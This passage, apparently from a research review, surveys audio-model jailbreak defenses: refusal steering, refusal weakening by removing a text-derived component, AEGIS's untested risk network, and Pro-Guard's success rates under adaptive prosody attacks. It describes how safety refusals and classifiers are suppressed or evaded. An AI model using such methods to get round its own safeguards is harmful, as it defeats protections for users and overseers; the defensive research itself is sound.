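SARSteer found that methods for steering text models toward refusal fail on audio, because audio produces very different internal representations. This seems to conflict with Foo and Lee, who weakened refusals of spoken requests by removing a component calculated from text. Both could be right, since suppressing a refusal may be easier than inducing one, and models differ in how closely their representations of speech and text match.

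AEGIS needs access to a model's internals, so only the company running the model can install it. It also offers little obvious protection against hidden instructions with harmless wording, because its risk score comes from training on harmful requests.

### Attackers who know the defense

Luo and colleagues describe research on attacks as mature and research on defenses as underdeveloped. A large part of that imbalance is the lack of adaptive tests, in which the attacker targets the defense itself. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that they tried no such attack on AEGIS. AEGIS computes its risk score with a small neural network, and nobody has shown how well that network withstands an attacker trying to keep the score low.

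*Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (2026) includes one of the few adaptive tests of a defense against spoken jailbreaks. The defense, Pro-Guard, combines three signals: the risk in the words, unusual intonation or rhythm, and the risk in the model's response. On Qwen2-Audio, the full version let 3.2% of attacks succeed and wrongly flagged 2.0% of harmless inputs, with a delay of 0.28 seconds. A version that doesn't need access to the model's internals let 6.3% succeed and wrongly flagged 2.8%.

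When attackers adapted to Pro-Guard, their success rate rose from the low single digits to the low teens. A developer who had seen only the first result would have expected perhaps a quarter as many successful attacks. The higher rate was still below the rate without a defense. The researchers describe Pro-Guard as a pilot that may make attacks harder, not as robust protection.
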